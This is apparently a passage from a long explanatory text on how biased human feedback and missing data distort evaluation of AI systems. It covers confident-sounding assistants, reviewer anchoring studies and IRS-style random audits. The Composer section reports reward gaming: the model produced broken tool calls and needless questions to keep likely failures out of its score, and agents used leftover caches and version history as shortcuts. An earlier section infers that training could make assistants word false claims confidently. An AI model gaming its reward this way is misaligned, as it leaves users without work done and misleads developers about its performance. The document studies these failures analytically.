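Confident wording therefore saves 0.4 × *q* points on average, so the reward for sounding confident is greatest for the claims that are most likely to be false. The saving is zero for a claim that is certainly true, 0.12 points for a claim with a 30% chance of being false, and 0.36 points for one with a 90% chance.

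In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers whose wording varies partly by chance, and training makes the patterns in higher-scoring answers more likely. If confident answers on obscure topics lose fewer points than hedged ones, the model will tend to give more confident answers on those topics. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive and nothing in it represents the fact that people check its answers.

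The result depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the developer also adds a point for every claim that a check confirms. A hedged claim then earns 0.5 × (1 − 2*q*) on average and a confident one 0.1 × (1 − 2*q*), where *q* is the probability that the claim is false. The highest-scoring assistant would hedge claims that are probably true, to attract checks that it will probably pass, and state claims that are probably false with confidence, which is the opposite of how hedges should be used. An assistant that couldn't tell which of the 200 doubtful claims were false would keep hedging them all, since only 30% are false.

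Dividing each point by the probability that the answer gets checked, as in inverse probability weighting, removes both incentives. But the developer needs to know these probabilities and update them whenever users' habits change.

Only part of this loop rests on measurements. Villavicencio and colleagues showed experimentally that the way an assistant presents an answer can change how often people check it, and Anthropic found a related correlation in real conversations. These studies did not measure the checking rates of 10% for confident claims and 50% for hedged ones, or retrain a model on the errors that users caught. The claim that such training would make false claims sound more confident, and that people would then check them less, is an inference from the scoring rule. Researchers did observe a related loop during the training of a coding assistant, which a later section describes.

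### Checking the doubtful claims first

Uneven checking can be sensible, since people with limited time should check the claims most likely to be wrong. If the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, people can use its hedges to identify those claims. In the original example, 30% of hedged claims and 5% of confident ones were false. People would find 54 errors on average if they used all 180 checks on hedged claims, compared with nine if they used them all on confident claims.

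This is a good argument for a user who wants to catch as many errors as possible, at least when all errors do equal harm. But it depends on hedged claims being wrong more often than confident ones, and checking only hedged claims can't establish that. After the rewording, 11.6% of the assistant's confident claims would be false, more than twice as many as before, but people would check 70 hedged claims and find no errors. A developer who looked only at those checks might conclude that the assistant had become more accurate and now hedged too much.

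The checks on confident claims would reveal the change. If 5% of those claims were still false, 86 checks would find about four errors on average, with only about a 1% chance of finding ten or more. Far fewer checks would prove little even if they found no errors, because ruling out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 randomly chosen checks without an error.

Assistants may also be poorly calibrated to begin with. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods of estimating a model's uncertainty often give high confidence to wrong answers. Even if one version of an assistant is well calibrated, the next may not be, because training on the errors people happened to catch can change how often its confident claims are correct. A developer who wants users to rely on the assistant's confident wording therefore has to retest a random sample of confident claims after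 each round of training.

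## Reviewers who see the AI's answer before they check it

Companies also pay people to check AI outputs. Unlike everyday users, these reviewers do not choose which answers to check, but they often see the AI's answer before they start. As a result, they may put less effort into a case when the AI seems sure, and they may reach a different verdict from the one they would have reached alone. If their verdict changes, the entry still counts as observed, but its recorded value depends partly on the system under review, as in the earlier example where a displayed average raised a film rating from three stars to four.

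### Less effort when the AI is sure

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured participants' effort in an online fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, from a database in which 65% were true. Each statement appeared next to GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and greater accuracy also raised their chance of winning $20.

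People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the probability at 50%. They also consulted outside sources less often. The researchers chose their measures of effort in advance, in a 2024 plan called *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*.

The 40% figure compares different statements, and those the AI is sure about are also somewhat easier for people. The second stage, with 80,000 judgements, helps separate the effect of seeing the AI's estimate from the effect of easier statements, because participants judged some statements without seeing the estimate. Seeing it reduced the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. The reduction was 7.0 seconds when the estimate was above 75%, but only 1.0 second when it was between 25% and 75%. Seeing the estimate therefore makes people work less on confident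 cases, though it probably doesn't account for the whole 40%.

The lost effort did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have reached the right verdict using their own information, without the AI's estimate. That rate fell by 2.7 percentage points for statements that the AI rated very likely to be false, and hardly changed for the rest.

### Advice that people underuse

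Participants could have matched the AI's accuracy by copying it. If *x* is the AI's estimate, accepting whichever verdict it favours is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The first stage gave these results:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy from copying the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

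Participants improved the results a lot when the AI was unsure, but made them slightly worse when it was confident, mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. These results are evidence against the idea that reviewers simply trust AI too much.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave to each source, using odds. Suppose half of all statements are true, a reviewer's own research makes a statement twice as likely to be false as true, and the AI independently makes it four times as likely to be true as false. The correct combination is 4 × 1/2 = 2, or two to one in favour of true. Participants behaved roughly as if they raised the AI's odds to the power of 0.8 and their own to the power of 1.6:

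4^0.8 × (1/2)^1.6 = 1

They would therefore consider the statement equally likely to be true or false. In an earlier study of professional radiologists, the powers were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists' own judgement. With the same odds, a radiologist would lean towards false, mainly because radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

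### Confident cases without new labels

The best policy in this experiment lets the AI judge a statement alone if its estimate is below 33% or above 69%. It sends the other statements to people and shows them the estimate. In the second stage, this policy was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who judged every statement while seeing the AI's estimate.

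But if a fact-checking service adopted this policy, it would get no new human labels for the confident cases. Those cases would have zero probability of being observed, which violates positivity, and the service could miss a later drop in the AI's accuracy on them. This is an inference from the policy, not a result of the experiment, which used statements whose truth was already on record.

If the AI decides 860 of 1,000 statements a week and its accuracy on them falls from 92% to 82% because the topics have changed, it makes 86 more errors a week. But reviewers see only the other 140 statements, where accuracy may not have changed. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate the AI as the data slowly shift. This requires statements with both an AI estimate and a known correct answer, and the policy doesn't produce any for cases where the AI is confident.

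The share of statements that people don't review grows as models improve. Using the same data on human accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. Under that policy, people would judge 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and their work would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Sol agreed with the database on 86.4% of statements. Its true accuracy is probably higher, because the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 disagreements the researchers examined.

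Confident cases can contain many errors even when the AI is rarely wrong about them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a similar division of work at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI checker rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and people rated the 280 on which its confidence was 62% or lower. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The published figures imply that the AI checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences left to the AI. The researchers could count these errors only because they already had trusted labels for every sentence.

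### Errors in emissions reports

Reviewers can also put in the effort and still accept a wrong answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value labelled as AI-generated. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

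They varied three things at random, which made eight conditions:

- The first three values were either all correct or all wrong.
- People who marked a value as wrong either did or did not have to enter the correct one.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category. When recognising the error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%.

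Neither the first three values nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Having to enter the correct value made people flag fewer values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with this requirement, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. A developer who estimates an AI's error rate from the share of values that reviewers flag would get a lower estimate just by requiring reviewers to enter corrections.

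People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, and fewer than half the participants answered the attitude survey.

Everyone in the study saw a suggested value, so the study can't show how many errors people missed because of the suggestion. Some of the tables were also hard. In one, the suggested value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and 79% of people overruled it.

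### One model scored against two answer keys

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people marked which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations. Some groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, while a comparison group worked without suggestions. The main part used 200 excerpts about vaccines and the pandemic. Five people marked each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

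The researchers then scored GPT-4's suggestions against people's choices using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the right themes and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the choices of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions were the same both times, so the whole increase came from the difference in people's choices.

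The labels also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. People working alone identified four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people with GPT-4's suggestions identified 19.

Choosing themes for an excerpt is partly subjective, so GPT-4's suggestions may have helped people notice some they had overlooked. But a developer who used the second answer key would be measuring GPT-4 partly against itself, and could not detect this from agreement among reviewers. The five people unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when they worked alone, but 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on the form. A team that treats agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the second answer key.

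### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

More time for research does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

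GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final accuracy was 74% without the research suggestions and 73% with them, so they did no better than if they had always accepted its answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Some said they concluded that the AI was correct because they had found nothing to contradict it.

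That reasoning can be sound in a single case. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If a search finds no problem, the chance that the answer is right rises to

0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 83%.

But a researcher who reasoned this way would still lose confidence in wrong answers on average. Confidence would rise to 83% for 60% of the wrong answers and fall to zero for the other 40%, so the average would drop from 75% to 50%. The average rise that Recchia and colleagues found therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to finding no contradiction, or to evidence that supported only part of the answer.

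Other explanations are possible. Participants may have given GPT-4's answer too little weight at first and corrected this later. The web pages they found might also have misled people who had never seen the answer, but the study had no such group for comparison.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse results. People exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they asked it nothing. Hard questions may lead to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering if you know and otherwise accepting what the model says.

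A reviewer who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work, without anyone assessing the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, for a score of 55. The model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. If the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 97, and the gain over the model alone shrinks from 16 points to 2. Whenever the person defers, the recorded human verdict is a copy of the model's answer, so it can't show whether that answer was wrong.

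### Why weighting does not repair a wrong verdict

Inverse probability weighting corrects for which cases people check, and takes their verdicts as given. In the first section's example of 1,000 claims, people checked a tenth of the confident claims and half of the hedged ones, and weighting gave the correct total of 100 false claims. Now suppose that reviewers see the assistant's wording and recognise only half of the false confident claims they check. On average, they find two instead of four, along with the usual 30 false hedged claims. The weighted total is

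2/0.1 + 30/0.5 = 80 false claims, instead of 100.

The weights are correct, and checking all 1,000 claims would also give 80. If *p* is the chance that someone checks a false claim and *d* the chance that they then recognise it as false, its expected contribution is

*p* × *d* × 1/*p* = *d*

The error in the verdict remains after the observation probability cancels out. Reviewers can also reject true claims. If they wrongly reject 5% of the 900 true ones, that adds 45 and brings the total to 125.

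To correct for this, a developer needs to know how often reviewers make each kind of mistake. If *m* is the error rate after weighting, *d* the average share of false claims that reviewers recognise and *f* the share of true claims they reject, the true error rate is

(*m* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 10%.

### Cases with known answers

A team can estimate *d* and *f* by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows, but these need to be as hard as the real ones. Suppose reviewers check 100 wrong emissions figures, all of which break the reporting rules. At the rate that Beck and colleagues found, they would catch 31. If the team had estimated *d* as 0.82 from swapped digits, which are easier to catch, it would conclude that there were only 38 errors (31 / 0.82).

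Schroeder and colleagues included two easy questions in each person's task to test basic understanding. People failed 11.6% of them, and this rate did not change significantly when they saw AI suggestions. The questions therefore did not reveal the large shift in the other labels.

There is less reason to expect that reviewers become more alert when they know about errors. In the emissions study, people who had just seen three wrong values did not catch more errors afterwards. This is only a partial test, because nobody told them the values were wrong.

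There is also little evidence that paying reviewers for accuracy helps. Bonuses had no meaningful effect in the emissions study or in a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues in which people could question a chatbot. Hiring sceptical reviewers might help, but they also reject more correct answers.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of helping people with the sentences that the AI checker was least sure about. Without help, people were right 69.3% of the time. Only showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy, which rose to 73.3%.

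This display raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, though people still rejected or failed to use correct advice 14% of the time. When the AI was wrong, this addition made people do worse than they would have alone.

In a later round, after the pool of reviewers had gained practice, the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the AI's full output lowered it. Reviewers who see only the evidence still aren't fully independent of the AI, because it selects what they read.

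Another option is to show arguments for both answers. In the preliminary experiment, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes more fully, this improved accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, but not overall. Jain and colleagues found that showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were less likely to rely too much on AI if they had to decide before seeing its advice. But deciding first doesn't remove the AI's influence. The participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues also answered first, and still became more confident in wrong answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar test with pathology experts, who made one estimate alone and another after seeing an AI's. In their final estimates, they weighted their own first estimate at 0.55 and the AI's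 at 0.44, and the AI influenced them whether its advice would help or harm. The influence seemed stronger under time pressure.

For collecting data, it matters more that the team records the answer each reviewer gives before seeing the AI's and uses it as the label. That first answer can't depend on what the AI said about the case, even if the reviewer later changes their mind. First answers may be less accurate, but some of their errors are random and cancel out when several people judge the same case. In the first round of the DeepMind study, reviewers working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict was right 80.6%. A majority vote can't remove an error that all the reviewers copied from the same AI.

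Hiding the AI's answer completely may barely reduce accuracy if people judge only uncertain cases. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested a policy that automated the confident cases and gave people the rest without the AI's individual estimates. It was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 74.9% when people saw the estimates, a difference that could easily be chance. When people had to judge every statement, hiding the estimates lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. The policy with hidden estimates would give a developer independent labels for the uncertain cases. To get independent labels for confident cases too, the developer would have to send some of them to reviewers, for example by random sampling, which a later section covers.

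## A coding assistant that learned to avoid being scored

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer. In March 2026, the company disclosed that Composer, while being trained on live use, had started to produce outputs that kept its likely failures out of the score. The incentive was much like the one to reword doubtful claims, and here it changed the behaviour of a real product. Composer works through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, run a command or edit code.

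### A new version every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the training cycle:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from their sessions.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
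4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, the new version goes out to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the data come from the same version it is training, or nearly so. Training on data from older versions would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

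Coding models train mostly in simulated environments. These can copy a programmer's computer closely, but the programmer is much harder to simulate, and live training avoids that problem.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a test on live users. The improved model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two of the company's measures. "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's proposed code changes that remain after a fixed time. A language model also reads users' replies, counting a pasted error report as a sign of dissatisfaction and a move to the next feature as a sign that the agent did its job.

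### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

At first, Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

In the second failure, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not lower that part. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never started to discourage questions, no matter how many it asked. According to Jackson and colleagues, the editing rate would have fallen sharply if nobody had intervened.

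They describe Composer as having "figured out" that broken calls avoided penalties. Training can produce this behaviour without any such insight. When an attempt fails, training makes that kind of attempt less likely on similar tasks. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 100%, other outputs become more likely, including broken calls, even if broken calls earn no reward of their own.

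### When avoidance pays

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, its expected reward is

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1

This is negative when *q* is below one half, so the model does better on such tasks by producing something that Cursor will discard.

Take 100 tasks, of which 60 are easy (*q* = 0.9) and 40 are hard (*q* = 0.2):

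| | Scored tasks | Expected successes | Measured success rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model attempts everything | 100 | 54 + 8 = 62 | 62% | 24 |
| It avoids the hard tasks | 60 | 54 | 90% | 48 |

The measured success rate rises from 62% to 90% and the reward doubles, but users get eight fewer tasks done. In missing-data terms, the outcomes of the hard tasks are missing not at random, because the model avoids tasks it would probably have failed.

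Avoidance also reduces failed attempts from 38 to 6. If a bad edit really hurt users as much as a good one helped them, they would be better off with the model declining the hard tasks. But users can't tell from a broken tool call that the model is declining, and an unnecessary question wastes their time.

The threshold can also rise during training. Many methods subtract an average reward from each score, so that only better-than-average results become more likely. If the average covers all scored tasks, it starts at 0.24 in this example, and an attempt is worthwhile only if 2*q* − 1 exceeds 0.24, so *q* must be above 0.62. Once the hard tasks have dropped out, the average is 0.8 and *q* must be above 0.9, so even a task with an 80% chance of success would be worth avoiding. Cursor has not said whether its live training used such an average.

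Discarding examples can have similar effects in simulated training. Some developers leave out attempts that exceed the maximum length because the model couldn't finish them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites two teams that studied this. One found that it made outputs grow too long too quickly, and the other found that it made answers to short and medium-length problems clearer and more accurate. Cursor saw no benefit in small tests and kept the overlong attempts in.

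### Repairing the reward

Cursor fixed the first failure by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a real attempt is better whenever its chance of success, *q*, is above zero, because its expected reward of 2*q* − 1 is then above −1. The penalty makes sense because a broken call is known to have failed.

A bad tool call is weaker evidence about the whole task, though, since an agent may make hundreds of calls and recover from one bad one. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the reminder changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, for that step only, to give similar probabilities without the reminder.

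Questions are harder to score because some are useful, and counting every question as a failure would discourage those too. The invented example below compares three rules. Under the third, the model receives the reward for the task's eventual outcome, minus 0.2 for the interruption.

| Request | Success chance without asking | Success chance after asking | Value of editing now | Question scored 0 | Question scored −1 | Question scored by final result |
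|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Ambiguous | 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Clear but hard | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |

To maximize its score, the model should ask about the hard request if a question scores 0, even though the answer won't help. If a question scores −1, the model should guess what the ambiguous request means, even though asking would double the chance of success. Only the third rule makes it ask about the ambiguous request and not the others.

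That rule leaves a gap, because some users never answer. The log may look the same whether a user left because the question was annoying or because it was time for lunch. Cursor says it usually gets feedback within an hour of a suggested edit, but it expects longer waits as agents take on longer tasks.

Cursor changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but hasn't published the new formula. A stable rate doesn't show that the model asks at the right times, since it could ask about clear requests and guess at ambiguous ones without changing the rate. Separate tests can check this. Cursor tested Composer 2 on ambiguous prompts and on questions it should answer without editing code.

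Whether to count a missing result as a failure also depends on what the score is for. In the Composer 2 report, Cursor gave GPT-5.4 a 0 on five tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public test, because OpenAI's safety filters refused them. That is fair if the score represents how much work a user would get done, but it may understate what the model can do.

### What the reported gains leave open

The improvements to Composer 1.5 are hard to interpret because Jackson and colleagues do not report how many users took part in the test, how long it ran or how large the margins of error were. They also do not say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points, or whether the test took place before or after the repairs.

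The timing matters because avoidance could raise the share of edits that persist. In the example with 100 tasks, the model would need to avoid only three or four of the 40 hard ones to raise the measured success rate by a relative 2.28%. The Keep Rate has the same weakness, since it covers only changes the agent proposed. Avoidance may not have caused the reported gain. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence against it, because people who get pointless questions would probably complain more, but that evidence is limited because users who give up and close the session send no follow-up.

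A more informative report would give the number of tasks completed per 100 requests, counting requests that ended in a question or a broken call. It would also include how common the two failures became and how long they lasted.

An incorrect edit can persist because nobody has examined it. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 sets of changes made with the coding agent Claude Code. The paper leaves open whether such high acceptance leads to lasting quality.

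### Whether real users expose the problem sooner

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. A model could exploit any step from collecting the data to calculating the reward. But they argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their tasks done and object when they aren't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

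This works only if users' objections reach the people or software that can act on them. In the first failure, Cursor threw away the example, so nothing the user did next could lower the reward. In the second, an unnecessary question might have annoyed the user, but the part of the reward based on edits had no edit to score. The paper makes its argument conditional on the reward capturing what users want, and in both cases it didn't.

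Cursor noticed the fall in editing through monitoring but does not say in its post how it discovered the broken calls. The editing rate measures the model's behaviour, and engineers can also track it in a simulation.

In one kind of simulated task, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. It once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Cursor caught this and similar shortcuts with AI monitoring tools. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that agents had also searched a project's version history for the solution. In all these cases, the score alone would have looked good, so detecting the shortcuts required examining how the model had achieved it.

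Users can also take a long time to expose a fault. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in April that two months of complaints about the quality of Claude Code were justified. The causes were three faults in the software around the model, not reward hacking. But a system that released a new version every five hours would go through nearly 300 versions during a similar delay.

The argument is stronger for problems that only a person would notice. A simulated user might patiently answer every question, while a real one gets tired of them. Live use provides information a simulation may lack, but Cursor still has to record it and include it in the reward or in its monitoring. The company could test which setting exposes faults sooner by introducing the same known fault in both and measuring how long each takes to reveal it.

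### Code suggestions that programmers never see

Cursor had already used live training for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Frequent wrong suggestions would be very distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it is worth

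0.75*p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

As with Composer's discarded examples, the model gets 0 for avoiding a result that would probably be bad. But here the designers intended this, and it is reasonable because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can just keep typing when no suggestion appears. A programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug, however, still has the bug after a broken tool call.

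Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a similar threshold from the programmer's time. A suggestion is not worth showing if its chance of acceptance is below

(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

Suppose checking takes three seconds, writing takes 20, editing takes five, and there is no wait. The threshold is then 3/(20 − 5), or 20%. In practice, the researchers could not predict these times well, so they used the predicted chance of acceptance with a cautious cut-off.

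They tested this on 168,000 suggestions that GitHub's assistant Copilot had already shown to 535 programmers. Their method could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. Hiding them would have raised the acceptance rate by 7.2%, but programmers would have lost about 2,100 suggestions they had accepted.

The acceptance rate can therefore rise while the number of useful suggestions falls. That doesn't seem to have happened with the Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025, which made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. If programmers would have rejected every suggestion that was withheld, withholding them would alone have raised the rate by about 27%. No real filter is that precise, so the suggestions that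 Tab still made probably improved as well.

Acceptance is an imperfect reward even for suggestions that people see. Suppose programmers would accept a ten-line suggestion 20% of the time and its first line alone 60% of the time. A reward for each acceptance favours the single line, although the longer suggestion yields an average of two accepted lines and the single line yields 0.6. Mozannar and colleagues found that using acceptance to choose between suggestions can favour such fragments over complete pieces of code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for how many accepted characters programmers keep. Cursor's full reward for Tab also depends on the size of a suggestion.

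A missing response can also be recorded as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training that records a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if they were reading documentation or had left the room. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%, so a rejection often reflects what the programmer was doing as much as the quality of the code.

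Mozannar and colleagues could count the accepted suggestions that their filter would have hidden, but only because Copilot had shown every suggestion. Once a filter is running, new logs contain no responses to the suggestions it hides. Tab's training involves some randomness, so suggestions just below the threshold may still appear occasionally, but those far below it may almost never appear.

Random checks, the subject of the next section, would fill this gap while adding few unwanted suggestions. If the filter had shown a random 1% of the 42,000 suggestions it hid, programmers would have seen 420 of them and accepted about 21. If the acceptance rate for such suggestions later doubled, the rise to about 42 acceptances would reveal the change. The remaining 380 or so unwanted suggestions would be spread over 535 people.

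## Tax audits and AI labels checked with known probabilities

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, learns whether a tax return is accurate only by auditing it. It uses predictions to choose most audits because this brings in more money than choosing at random. But these audits reveal little about returns that look accurate, so the IRS also audits a smaller random sample. Developers can divide their checks of an AI's claims the same way. In both cases, whoever draws the sample sets the probability that each item is checked, so they don't have to estimate it from a log.

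### Audits for revenue and audits for research

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of IRS audit. Operational audits are meant to collect unpaid tax. They focus on specific issues, and the IRS is more likely to choose returns that a statistical model rates as likely to need a large correction. Research audits examine a return almost line by line. To choose returns for them, the IRS groups returns by income and tax credits claimed, then samples at random within each group. It samples some groups more heavily than others and uses weights to correct for this.

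The research audits help estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS also uses their results to train the model that helps choose operational audits. It does not train the model on the results of operational audits, which avoids the kind of feedback loop described for policing.

Random audits burden honest taxpayers. In the data that Henderson and colleagues studied, 53% of random audits led to a correction of less than $200.

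### One set of audits for both purposes

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether a single set of audits could both raise revenue and measure evasion. They treated the research audits for tax years 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the correct result for every return. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using 500 features of each return. Results arrived a year late, so the algorithm chose at random for the first two years. After each year's results, it estimated the average correction across all returns. The researchers repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

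The greedy algorithm always audits the returns with the highest predicted corrections. It then estimates the population average from its own predictions. The researchers' alternative, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts the correction for each return.
2. The algorithm groups returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. It draws a bin, favouring those with higher predictions, and then draws a return at random from that bin.
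4. It estimates the population average by inverse probability weighting.

One setting controls how strongly the draw favours high predictions, and another can guarantee each bin a minimum chance of being drawn. The table shows two versions of this method and a mostly greedy algorithm that chooses some returns at random but still uses its predictions for the estimate.

| Method | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits with little or no correction |
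|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, less noise | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling found about 95% as much tax as the greedy algorithm, and the difference could be due to chance. Its estimates had almost no bias but were very noisy. Counting both bias and noise, a greedy estimate is typically off by about 19% and an estimate from the first adaptive version by about 31%, so the greedy estimate, though biased, would usually be closer in any single year.

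This comparison leaves out two advantages of the unbiased method. First, its errors tend to cancel out over time. If nine yearly estimates erred independently, their average would typically be off by about 10%, while the greedy algorithm's 16% bias would remain. Second, the size of the greedy algorithm's bias is unknown outside a study like this one, where the researchers already had the result for every return. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many public purposes unless they are guaranteed to be unbiased.

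The greedy algorithm's high revenue may not carry over to real audits. The algorithm explored by accident, because its predictions were often wrong and the mix of returns changed from year to year. It also chose from a pool that was already a random sample. Henderson and colleagues warn that this kind of exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

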